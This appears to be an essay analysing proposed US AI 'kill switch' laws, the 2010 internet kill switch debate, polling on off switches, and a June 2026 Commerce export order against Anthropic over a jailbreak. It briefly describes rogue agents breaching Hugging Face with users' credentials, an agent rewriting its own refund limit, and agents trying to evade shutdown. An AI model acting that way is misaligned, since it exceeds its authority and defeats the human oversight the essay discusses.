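The law may seem unnecessary if developers can already stop their hosted models. The best reply is that companies can neglect emergency equipment they rarely use, and a mandate would give them a reason to maintain and test it. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, found that 79% of organizations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, compared with the 60% Kiteworks had forecast. This shows that organizations can put agents to work before they have a tested way of stopping them. It does not show that frontier developers lack switches, because the respondents were mostly describing organizations that use AI.

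TechTarget reported that some companies were adding provisions similar to kill switches to their contracts with AI vendors. Such a contract can protect the customer that signs it, but not a third party whose servers the vendor's agents attack, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

Leaving control with the company also limits how much the mandate can achieve. Kennedy's bill would have left OpenAI's staff free to let the test run continue after the June 27 alert. The bill might not have applied at all, because the model mainly responsible for the later breach was never on sale.

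ControlAI, the advocacy group that supports Lieu's bill, considers company control insufficient for another reason. *An AI 'Kill Switch'* describes a hypothetical developer that notices a serious problem in a competitor's system and spends hours or days trying to persuade the right people to shut it down. The group also wants governments to be able to stop several companies' systems at once. Both arguments support adding a government power to order shutdowns, which would bring back the objections that Kennedy's version avoids. They do not show that a company-held switch is useless, because a government order would depend on the company having one that worked.

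On balance, requiring a tested switch for hosted frontier models is a modest demand with a modest benefit. It would help if a company wanted to stop its system and would otherwise be unable to, but not if the company saw no reason to stop.

### Who else could hold the switch

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that kill switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The answers vary widely across the available designs.

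| Design | Who decides | What stops | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Emergency Button Act, as Kennedy described it | The developer | An advanced model that it sells | When the developer chooses |
| AI Kill Switch Act's order power | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered model, wholly or in part | After a covered incident |
| Stop Rogue AI Act's standards | The organization whose network an agent uses | The agent's access and actions there | At any time |
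| MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch | The operator of the agents | A request, session, agent or company account | When the operator chooses |
| Chips that need a license | Whoever controls authorization | Computing power | When authorization is missing |

The Stop Rogue AI Act would give control over AI agents to the organizations they work in or attack. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on September 9, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026). ITPro's date of September 15 appears to be a mistake. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidance on keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them in real time and revoking their access. Federal agencies and contractors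 would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. Other organizations would also get guidance, but the release describes no duty to follow it.

Unlike Kennedy's bill or Lieu's, this approach can work when the victim does not know whose agents are attacking. Hugging Face did not know, so it could not have asked the right developer to stop them, but it could have cut off their access to its own systems if it had recognized them as intruders. However, the agents were using real users' credentials, which makes them harder to recognize, and if they had been blocked on one network, they could have tried another. The standards would therefore complement a developer's switch but could not replace it.

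The bill's backers include security and internet companies that could profit from the standards. Infoblox, which sells tools for managing internet domain names, praised the bill for promoting standards built on the domain name system. Its support is evidence that the industry considers this approach workable, but weaker evidence that this approach is the best one.

Some organizations can already buy a switch for their own agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product that halts agents by blocking the credentials they need, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). MuleSoft claims the stop order holds even if an agent tries to evade it. The same article describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would not run without valid authorization. Such a chip could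 stop a model whose developer refused to cooperate. It could also give whoever issued the authorization power over every lawful use of the chip, which makes it the closest of these designs to what critics of overreach fear.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) is a useful test case because it was meant to restrain government. It protects the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. State and local authorities may restrict them only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, a standard close to the strictest that American courts apply to laws burdening fundamental rights.

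The same Act requires organizations that let AI control critical infrastructure to develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of recognized standards, such as those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. As introduced, the bill also required the organization to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control. The enacted version dropped this explicit shutdown requirement, so supporters of a federal mandate cannot cite the Act as a law that already requires an off switch.

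Montana's law shows that legislators can defend a right to compute and still impose safety duties on dangerous uses. Its duty depends on how a system is used, whereas Kennedy's mandate would depend on the model itself. Under Montana's law, a small model that runs a power plant could be covered, while a much larger model that writes advertisements would not be.

The Montana Act does not bind Congress, but we can apply its test to Kennedy's idea. Preventing mass casualties would surely count as a compelling interest, and requiring a switch for only a few of the most capable hosted models could be narrow enough to pass. A mandate that covered every AI system that checks prescriptions would almost certainly fail.

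## Where the phrase "kill switch" comes from and how each side uses it

In its plainest sense, a kill switch is an emergency stop on a machine. Many motorboats have one with a cord that clips to the driver. If the driver falls overboard, the cord pulls loose and the engine stops without damage.

The phrase also came to cover disabling stolen phones. In 2014 Minnesota and California passed what the press called kill switch laws, which required new smartphones to let owners disable them remotely after a theft. The owner still decides, but sends the command over a network to a device in somebody else's hands.

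The boat's driver and the phone's owner each control a switch on their own property. The "internet kill switch" disputed in 2010, four years before the phone laws, would have given the government control of a switch on other people's networks, and opponents used the phrase as an accusation.

### The "internet kill switch" of 2010

Senators Lieberman, Collins and Carper announced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, S. 3480, on June 10, 2010. That evening McCullagh (2010) described its powers in *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power*, for the technology site CNET. The Department of Homeland Security would list companies, which could include broadband providers, search engines and software firms. Once the president declared an emergency, those companies "shall immediately comply with any emergency measure or action developed" by the department, or pay a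 fine. In return, the bill would shield companies that obeyed from most lawsuits, and the Treasury would cover damages for harm caused by an emergency order.

The label "kill switch" is older than Lieberman's bill. McCullagh wrote that the idea of a presidential kill switch for the internet was "not new", and cited a proposal by Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe to let the government "order the disconnection" of certain networks. According to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2011), that provision was so unpopular that an amendment removed it. People then applied the label to Lieberman's bill, and by the next morning a reader was sharing McCullagh's article on Twitter under the words "Internet Kill Switch". Suderman, in *Internet kill switch*, summed up Lieberman's solution as "Put the president in charge".

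Lieberman made the accusation easier to believe. The political news site IVN quoted him telling CNN that China could "disconnect parts of its Internet in case of war" and that "we need to have that here too".

He and Collins rejected the label in a June 23 fact sheet, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Myth vs. Reality* (2010). They argued that the president already had a much blunter power. Under Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a president who proclaims a war or a threat of war can close "any facility or station for wire communication" without first notifying Congress. The power lasts for up to six months after the threat ends. The Department of Homeland Security had testified eight days earlier that the president might rely on Section 706 during a cyberattack.

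By comparison, the senators said, their bill was narrow:

- An emergency measure would last 30 days at a time, and Congress would have to approve any extension past 120 days.
- The president would have to use the "least disruptive means feasible".
- Orders would reach only specific systems whose disruption would cause a national or regional catastrophe, such as mass casualties.
- Companies could propose their own security measures in place of the government's.

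McCullagh had reported that the president could renew the emergency power indefinitely. The fact sheet came out the day before the committee met to amend and vote on the bill, so the sponsors had probably added the 120-day limit after that report.

Some defenders of the bill applied the label to the older law instead. Claburn (2010), in *There's No (New) Internet Kill Switch*, quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. Paller said the bill contained no kill switch but existing law already did. Route Fifty's trade column *Let’s kill the kill-switch debate* (2010) argued that the worries had "more to do with politics and business than with cybersecurity".

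The argument from Section 706 is fair, but the senators claimed only that a president would be less likely to use the old power, not that he would lose it. The bill would have given him milder measures but more occasions to use them, because a cyber emergency need not involve a war. Lieu's 2026 argument has the same structure, with export controls as the older power, which his draft also leaves unchanged.

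The committee approved S. 3480 on June 24, but the full Senate never voted on it and it lapsed at the end of that Congress. In late January 2011, the Egyptian government cut off nearly all internet access in the country during mass protests, which made the sponsors' position harder to defend. On February 2, the advocacy group Free Press (2011) complained that the bill's definition of an emergency was vague and its checks ineffective, even though the senators had just repeated that they did not want a kill switch. The senators reintroduced the bill later that month as the Cybersecurity and Internet Freedom Act, with a clause denying the president any authority to shut down the internet, but it did not pass either. Reason wrote in 2026 that the effort "was abandoned", partly over fears for free speech, but did not mention this second attempt.

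### From an accusation to a title

The sponsors of the 2010 bill spent months denying that it was a kill switch, whereas the 2026 sponsors put the phrase in their title. The contrast is stronger in the publicity than in the legal text. In the U.S. House draft, "kill switch" appears only in the short title. The long title uses the phrase "a technical capability with respect to shutting down certain technology", which is no more vivid than Lieberman's wording.

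Senator Kennedy did the reverse. He left the phrase out of his bill's title, the AI Emergency Button Act, but used it freely in the Senate. The New York Sun quoted him as saying that a kill switch is "basically an emergency shut-off. It's all it is."

The phrase probably became usable because its target changed. In 2010, "internet kill switch" made people think of losing a service they used every day. In 2026, the sponsors asked them to imagine a rogue AI, which nobody would want to keep running. "AI kill switch" therefore draws attention away from the customers who would also be cut off if a hosted model were shut down, even though it works normally for them.

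The label is a poor guide to how well a bill limits the government. Lieberman and Collins, who rejected the label for their 2010 bill, promised a time limit and the least disruptive means. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on orders and requires only that they be proportionate. It also gives a company no right to substitute its own remedy, though the company could suggest one in a petition for reconsideration. But the 2010 bill extended to telecommunications, the power grid and the financial system, while the 2026 bill would initially apply to a small number of AI companies.

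### Nvidia and the hidden remote control

In August 2025 the chip designer Nvidia used the phrase to mean a hidden remote control. China's cyber regulator had summoned the company over its H20 AI chips. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reproduced a news report in which the regulator said American experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, Nvidia was also under pressure at home because US policymakers were considering tracking requirements for chips.

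MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identified Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., as a former US government cybersecurity official. Reber responded for the company in NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, where he denied that the chips had any such control and argued that they never should. He reasoned that a control built into a chip is permanent, so a hacker who discovers how to use it can disable every machine that contains the chip. Nvidia's processors run in MRI scanners and air traffic radar. As a precedent, he cited the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip promoted by the National Security Agency that gave the government a backdoor. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with it.

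Reber also rejected the comparison with stolen phones, because a phone's owner chooses to use the remote lock and controls it. He compared a kill switch in a chip to a car whose dealer "keeps a remote control for the parking brake".

Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to say all this, because it wanted to sell chips in China. His security argument still has force against chips that need outside authorization to run, such as those proposed by the Center for a New American Security. It has much less force against the AI Kill Switch Act, which would not require changes to chips. Developers would use software on servers they already control, under a published law. An intruder who stole a developer's shutdown command could take its model offline, but developers already have such commands. The added risk would come mainly from any new connections or procedures the government required.

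The parking brake comparison fits the AI debate better if we think about the customer. A hospital that rents a frontier model is already like Reber's car buyer, because the developer can withdraw the model at any time. The order power would let an official tell the developer to withdraw it.

### Brakes, buttons and licenses

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act also use car comparisons. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". He meant that customers will trust an AI agent with more important work if its developer can stop it. Brad Carson wanted humans to have "both hands firmly on the wheel" and a foot ready at the brake.

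A brake is a milder image than a kill switch, and in one respect a more accurate one, because a driver can press it lightly. But it is normally the driver who presses it. Beall's argument therefore supports the capability mandate, under which the developer does the braking. It does little for the order power, under which the Secretary of Homeland Security tells the developer to stop, because customers might trust a product less if an official could have it switched off.

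Other supporters blur the same distinction. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said in the announcement that humans should "remain the ones who can say stop". Those humans could be a company's engineers or the Secretary, and most people who agree with the statement have probably not thought about which. Carson's other term, "off switch", also leaves open who holds it.

The critics' language is mostly about whoever holds the power. Thierer told Reason that a government-mandated kill switch over an information system is "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". He was warning about what officials might do with the power, which applies much more to Lieu's bill than to Kennedy's. Klaassen and Frazier ask in their title who should have a "license to kill" AI. A license is a permission, so the word fits the power to order a shutdown better than "switch" does, but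 it also suggests unrestricted discretion, which the draft does not give the Secretary.

On the day the bill was introduced, Politico wrote that it would let the department act against models "that the government deems too dangerous". Under the draft, officials could shut down a model only after something had already happened, but a reader of Politico's description would reasonably conclude that they could do so because they feared what the model might do.

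Both sides also borrow from science fiction. The sponsors speak of AI that "went rogue". The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, then objects that "good science fiction makes for bad policy". That objection has some merit as a criticism of the publicity. But the draft's definitions also cover ordinary failures, such as an agent that rewrites its own refund limit, and science fiction doesn't help in judging whether those deserve an emergency order.

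The least dramatic wording is the heading of the bill's main section, "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework". The second half seems to come from AI policy research. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a framework for responding to incidents after a model's release. A "correction" in this sense can be as small as restricting one capability.

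The bill's title makes it sound harsher than it has to be. This section heading is also misleading, because it suggests a milder bill than the text guarantees. The Secretary could leave the graduated measures out of her rule.

### Four things the phrase suggests

Neither federal bill matches what someone who knows only the name "kill switch" would probably expect, which is a single device that a government official controls and that instantly shuts everything down.

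| Expectation | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act, as described by Kennedy and the press |
|---|---|---|
| One device | No: the company needs the means to take four kinds of action | Unclear: The New York Sun wrote of "mechanisms" |
| Instant effect | Partly: an order binds at once, but has no fixed deadline | Apparently: companies could act "at a moment's notice" |
| Total shutdown | Possible, but an order could cover a single account | Possible, but slowing a model might be enough |
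| A government hand | Partly: the Secretary orders and the company acts | No: the company decides |

The name "kill switch" is most likely to mislead people about how quickly a shutdown would happen. A developer may be able to stop inference on its servers within minutes, but an order could come much later, because the Secretary first has to learn of the incident and go through the bill's procedure. A company that discovers the fault itself can stop its model without waiting for an order, so Kennedy's version is more like a switch than Lieu's.

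"Kill" is also the wrong verb, since a company can restart a model after shutting it down.

### What the polls measure

The sponsors' main evidence of public support is a poll finding from the AI Policy Institute, which does research and polling on AI. The institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 86% agreed with the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems," 6% disagreed and 9% were not sure. Agreement was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

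The announcement from Lieu's office overstated the poll result when it said that 86% support "requiring this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability". The poll statement did not mention a law, a developer, the Department of Homeland Security or a fine. The AI Policy Institute's own report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), acknowledges that the item "did not specify a mechanism". The word "guaranteed" does suggest that somebody should have to provide the switch, so the result fits the capability mandate reasonably well, but it does not measure support for the order power.

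The form of the question probably helped too. People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and this one came without an opposing argument, though the institute attached objections to many of its other questions.

| Proposal in the institute's survey | For | Against | Objection attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | 86% | 6% | No |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% | No |
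| No AI smarter than humans until companies can show control | 82% | 8% | No |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | Yes |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Yes |

Support for the three statements without objections varied by at most four points, although only one mentions a switch. Voters therefore seem to have been mostly expressing a general wish for control over AI, and the words "off switch" seem to have added little. The proposals with objections drew less support, but we cannot attribute the whole gap to the objections because the proposals also differ.

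Answers in the survey also changed with how a choice was presented. When the alternative was allowing local data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% of respondents chose to ban them. Support for the identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was allowing data centers with AI safeguards. The institute did not run a comparable test on the off switch.

The poll drew its likely voters from online panels that people choose to join, and it reported a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. The pollster is also close to the bill's supporters. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), Beall, whose organization endorsed the bill, called the institute's surveys "our polling". This connection is a reason to read the questions carefully, and the institute publishes them in full, but it is not a reason to think the numbers are false. In 2023 the institute paid the polling company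 YouGov to repeat some of its questions and reported that the results were similar.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll from June 18 and 19, comes closer to the order power. In it, 80% of adults favored letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. But when asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree over safety, only 49% chose the government, against 16% for the companies. Many people seem to like a government veto more than they trust the government to be right. Blocking a release is also easier to accept than shutting down a model that hospitals and businesses already use.

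In an October Associated Press-NORC poll that did not mention a switch, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). That is close to the institute's 86%, and again suggests that public support does not depend on the label.

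The phrase appeared in focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August. Conservatives and liberals used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. One of the script's six proposals was that "companies must have a 'kill switch' to turn off AI in a crisis". Engagious reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that participants supported all six, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals worried that the government would enforce the rules badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

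Participants in the August groups brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The phrase "kill switch" may not have prompted this, because the script for those groups also included the Hugging Face breach and acknowledged that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. The July groups had heard neither. Engagious's script also gave the switch to companies, so even this test leaves out the most disputed power.

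None of these polls or focus groups isolates the effect of the label, and neither the sponsors nor the critics quoted here cite an experiment that does. A pollster could test it by randomly dividing respondents into four groups and describing the same power as either a "kill switch" or a "shutdown capability", held by either the developer or the Secretary of Homeland Security. Comparing the two names would show the label's effect, and comparing the two holders would show how much of the 86% remains when the government can give the order. The sample would have to be larger than the institute's, because with about 1,000 people and similar weighting, a gap of less than about six points between the two names could easily be due to chance.

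## The abuse-of-power objection and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Critics of an order power worry most that officials will misuse it. Adam Thierer's prediction in Reason that the government would be likelier to use such a law wrongly than well is a short version of the objection. In full, it runs:

1. Officials use emergency powers for purposes other than the ones Congress had in mind.
2. An official who can shut down one company's product can punish firms the administration dislikes and spare its friends.
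3. The company loses its customers within hours, while courts and Congress take weeks or months to respond.
4. Congress should therefore not create the power.

The objection applies even if today's officials are no worse than most, because a statute outlasts the people who first use it. A supporter who trusts the current Secretary of Homeland Security has to trust every later one too.

The AI Kill Switch Act adds to this worry by giving the power to a Secretary whom the president picks and can dismiss at will, and who need not have technical training. The two officials whom the Secretary must consult serve the same president. A reasonable reply is that anyone who can cut off a product used by millions should answer to an elected president and to Congress, which a career engineer does not, but that is no protection when the pressure comes from the president.

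The closest real case is the Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic, which used export law rather than a shutdown statute but had much the same result.

### The dispute before the order

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations that would use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with safeguards meant to block hacking.

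Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. The Pentagon had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company had insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a designation no US business had received before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). MeriTalk reported that Anthropic filed two lawsuits in response, alleging illegal retaliation.

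The administration and Anthropic had also clashed over who could use Mythos. Officials approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The administration considered export controls at that point but held off when Anthropic revoked the company's access, according to *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026).

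The complaint that led to the order came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. On June 11, during a call with White House officials about another matter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned that his researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan reported that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

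### What Commerce ordered

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a company source who said the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. An administration official said officials had already spent hours that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model.

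The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard. Foreign persons included people in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, among them some of Anthropic's staff. The requirement would last until further notice, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violating it. He cited legal provisions but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

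By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone, because it could not tell which users were foreign. Lutnick had not formally ordered the company to cut off Americans. But according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned him that night and said the order meant taking the models down, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

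That phone call is the best evidence for the first premise. Lutnick used a power over exports to take a product away from Americans as well. He did not hide this aim, since the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before it sent the letter, but his openness does not bring the aim within the statute.

### The administration's case and Anthropic's answer

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defense. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The administration then acted reluctantly, according to his account in Fortune (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem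 or pause access.

Responding to the complaint that officials had singled Anthropic out, one official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats in the same way because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This argument has some force, because Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A small gap in the safeguards around such a model could matter more than the same gap around a weaker one, and on June 12 officials could not be sure how far the gap extended.

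In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export attorney found the government's case persuasive. The attorney reasoned that if a jailbreak might give foreigners access to dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical argument later.

Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also produce the one exploit demonstration in the Amazon report.

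Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it had outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she was not wholly independent either. More than 80 security executives and experts, some of them at Nvidia and Adobe, later signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

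A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first fixes inadequate. Outsiders could not easily weigh this claim because, as Duncan reported, the government had still not officially explained the order six days after issuing it.

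The order may have had another reason. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter, who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Fixing a jailbreak in Fable 5 would not have ended that group's access. An Anthropic spokesperson said that officials never raised Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls, so if it was a reason for the order, the company had no chance to respond to it.

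### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Commerce acted through an "is-informed" letter, which its export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, uses to notify one company confidentially that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the bureau has often sent such letters to chip companies about sales to China, but it had never sent one this broad.

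The law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the letter rested on two grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

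Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign military intelligence some factual basis. It found no precedent for using that fear to justify a license requirement for every foreign person in the world, which would cover a hospital in Toronto as well as a Russian spy agency.

A more basic problem is that Anthropic may not have been exporting anything. If a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, Anthropic sends back text but not the model's weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code.

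The rule for foreigners inside the United States has a similar limit. It treats the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person as an export to that person's home country. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access alone is not a release, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A user of Fable 5 never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

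Commerce's best reply is that access to a model can give away part of what makes it valuable, because others can train a new model on a huge number of its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the export rule on releases to foreigners in the US excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat with a model into a controlled release.

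The comparison isn't perfect, since distilling a model may be easier than reverse-engineering a program, but Commerce would still have to explain why a customer who asks twenty questions a day is receiving the model. Commerce had a stronger case for foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because the essay regards that access as probably a release. A court could have upheld the order for those employees and struck it down for customers.

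Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Anthropic protested but complied the same evening, taking the models offline, as most companies would if threatened with prosecution.

### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to an approved list of organizations, but Fable 5 remained under the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026). Commerce withdrew the order for both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

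The change was partly technical. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and reported that it stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic added that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view correctly, the finding is awkward for the administration because the old safeguards were in place on June 12, although safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious weakness in one place.

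Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to important new models, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government testing and research. Some of this built on existing cooperation. Lutnick linked the withdrawal to these promises, according to a letter that DW reported.

Congress had not required these commitments, though they may be good ones and a safety advocate might want a law requiring them. Anthropic made them while its two newest models were under government restrictions and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position can rarely wait for a court to decide whether an order is lawful, so an official can win concessions with an order that a judge might have struck down.

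"This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person familiar with the matter told Axios, adding that companies would not defy the White House.

### Whether it was punishment

The suspicion that the administration was punishing Anthropic has some basis. The Pentagon dispute was only months old. Sacks had earlier accused the company of being "woke" and of using fear to shape regulation in its favor. Lutnick's letter named only one developer, although rival models could apparently do what Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to do.

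There is also considerable evidence on the other side. Anthropic had told the government several times that Fable 5 was coming, and a source close to the company said that officials did not object. The complaint came from an investor in Anthropic, not from a political enemy. In the earlier dispute, officials dropped the idea of export controls once Anthropic cut off the Korean company, which suggests that they cared about the security problem. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

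On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Mayer Brown described a release that day as limited at the government's request but did not name the developer. The administration was therefore also pressing Anthropic's main rival, though with a request rather than an order backed by criminal penalties.

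On this evidence, retaliation is possible but unproven. Commerce made the question harder to settle by not disclosing its reasons. Just Security suggested that Commerce could end the speculation by publishing the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it, and how likely other models were to face the same restrictions.

The second premise, however, requires only that officials *can* single out a company. Lutnick did so without publishing a test that other developers also had to pass.

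The third premise is the best supported. Anthropic's models went offline less than five hours after the letter arrived. Four House members wrote to Lutnick on the sixth day. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the eleventh, claiming that the order exceeded Commerce's authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Both models came back, so the damage was not permanent, but customers who had built products on Fable 5 lost access to it for more than two weeks.

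Thierer's prediction is about how often officials would misuse a shutdown power, so one case cannot settle it. To test it, we would need to know how many orders a Secretary would issue over many years and how many would be justified.

### Three lessons from one order

Opponents of a government shutdown power can cite the June 2026 order as an early example of how such a power could be used. Even Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the order the "nuclear option" in *US Commerce Department effectively shuts down Anthropic's latest models*, a post that also complained of two years of underregulation. Bove wrote that Anthropic still risked having the government turn off its models whenever it saw fit.

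Representative Lieu, who thought export law was a poor fit, drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the government needed "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models (quoted in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch*, 2026).

Lieu had been more skeptical of the order in June, when he and three other House members wrote to Lutnick in a letter released by Congressman Sam Liccardo (2026). They asked for the factual basis of the order, whether other public models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. By July, according to Infostart's *Vészféket kaphat a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), Lieu was saying that the hacking abilities of Mythos and Fable were so serious that Commerce had been forced to act. He could doubt that this order was justified and still want a proper procedure for orders that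 are, but his July argument assumed a danger that he had asked Commerce to demonstrate in June.

Anthropic and Americans for Responsible Innovation take positions between those of Lieu and the critics. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order failed that standard. MeriTalk reported that Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation also accepted a power to block models in extraordinary situations, but wanted to insulate such decisions "from impulse and political favoritism".

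Anthropic received such an order and still endorsed the power behind it. A cynic could say that a large developer can afford to comply with a strict process and may hope that smaller rivals cannot. The power that Anthropic and Carson described is broader than the one in Lieu's draft, which requires the Secretary to wait for a covered incident.

Carson endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, but the bill falls short of the standard he set in June because it does little to insulate the decision from politics. According to Axios, Trump himself directed Lutnick to call Amodei on June 12. Moving the power to Homeland Security would change who signs the order, but the president could still ask for one. The duty to consult would not help much either, because one of the two officials the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult is the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June letter. Requiring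 a judge to approve the order, before or soon after it takes effect, would come closer to what Carson asked for.

### Whether a new statute would restrain officials

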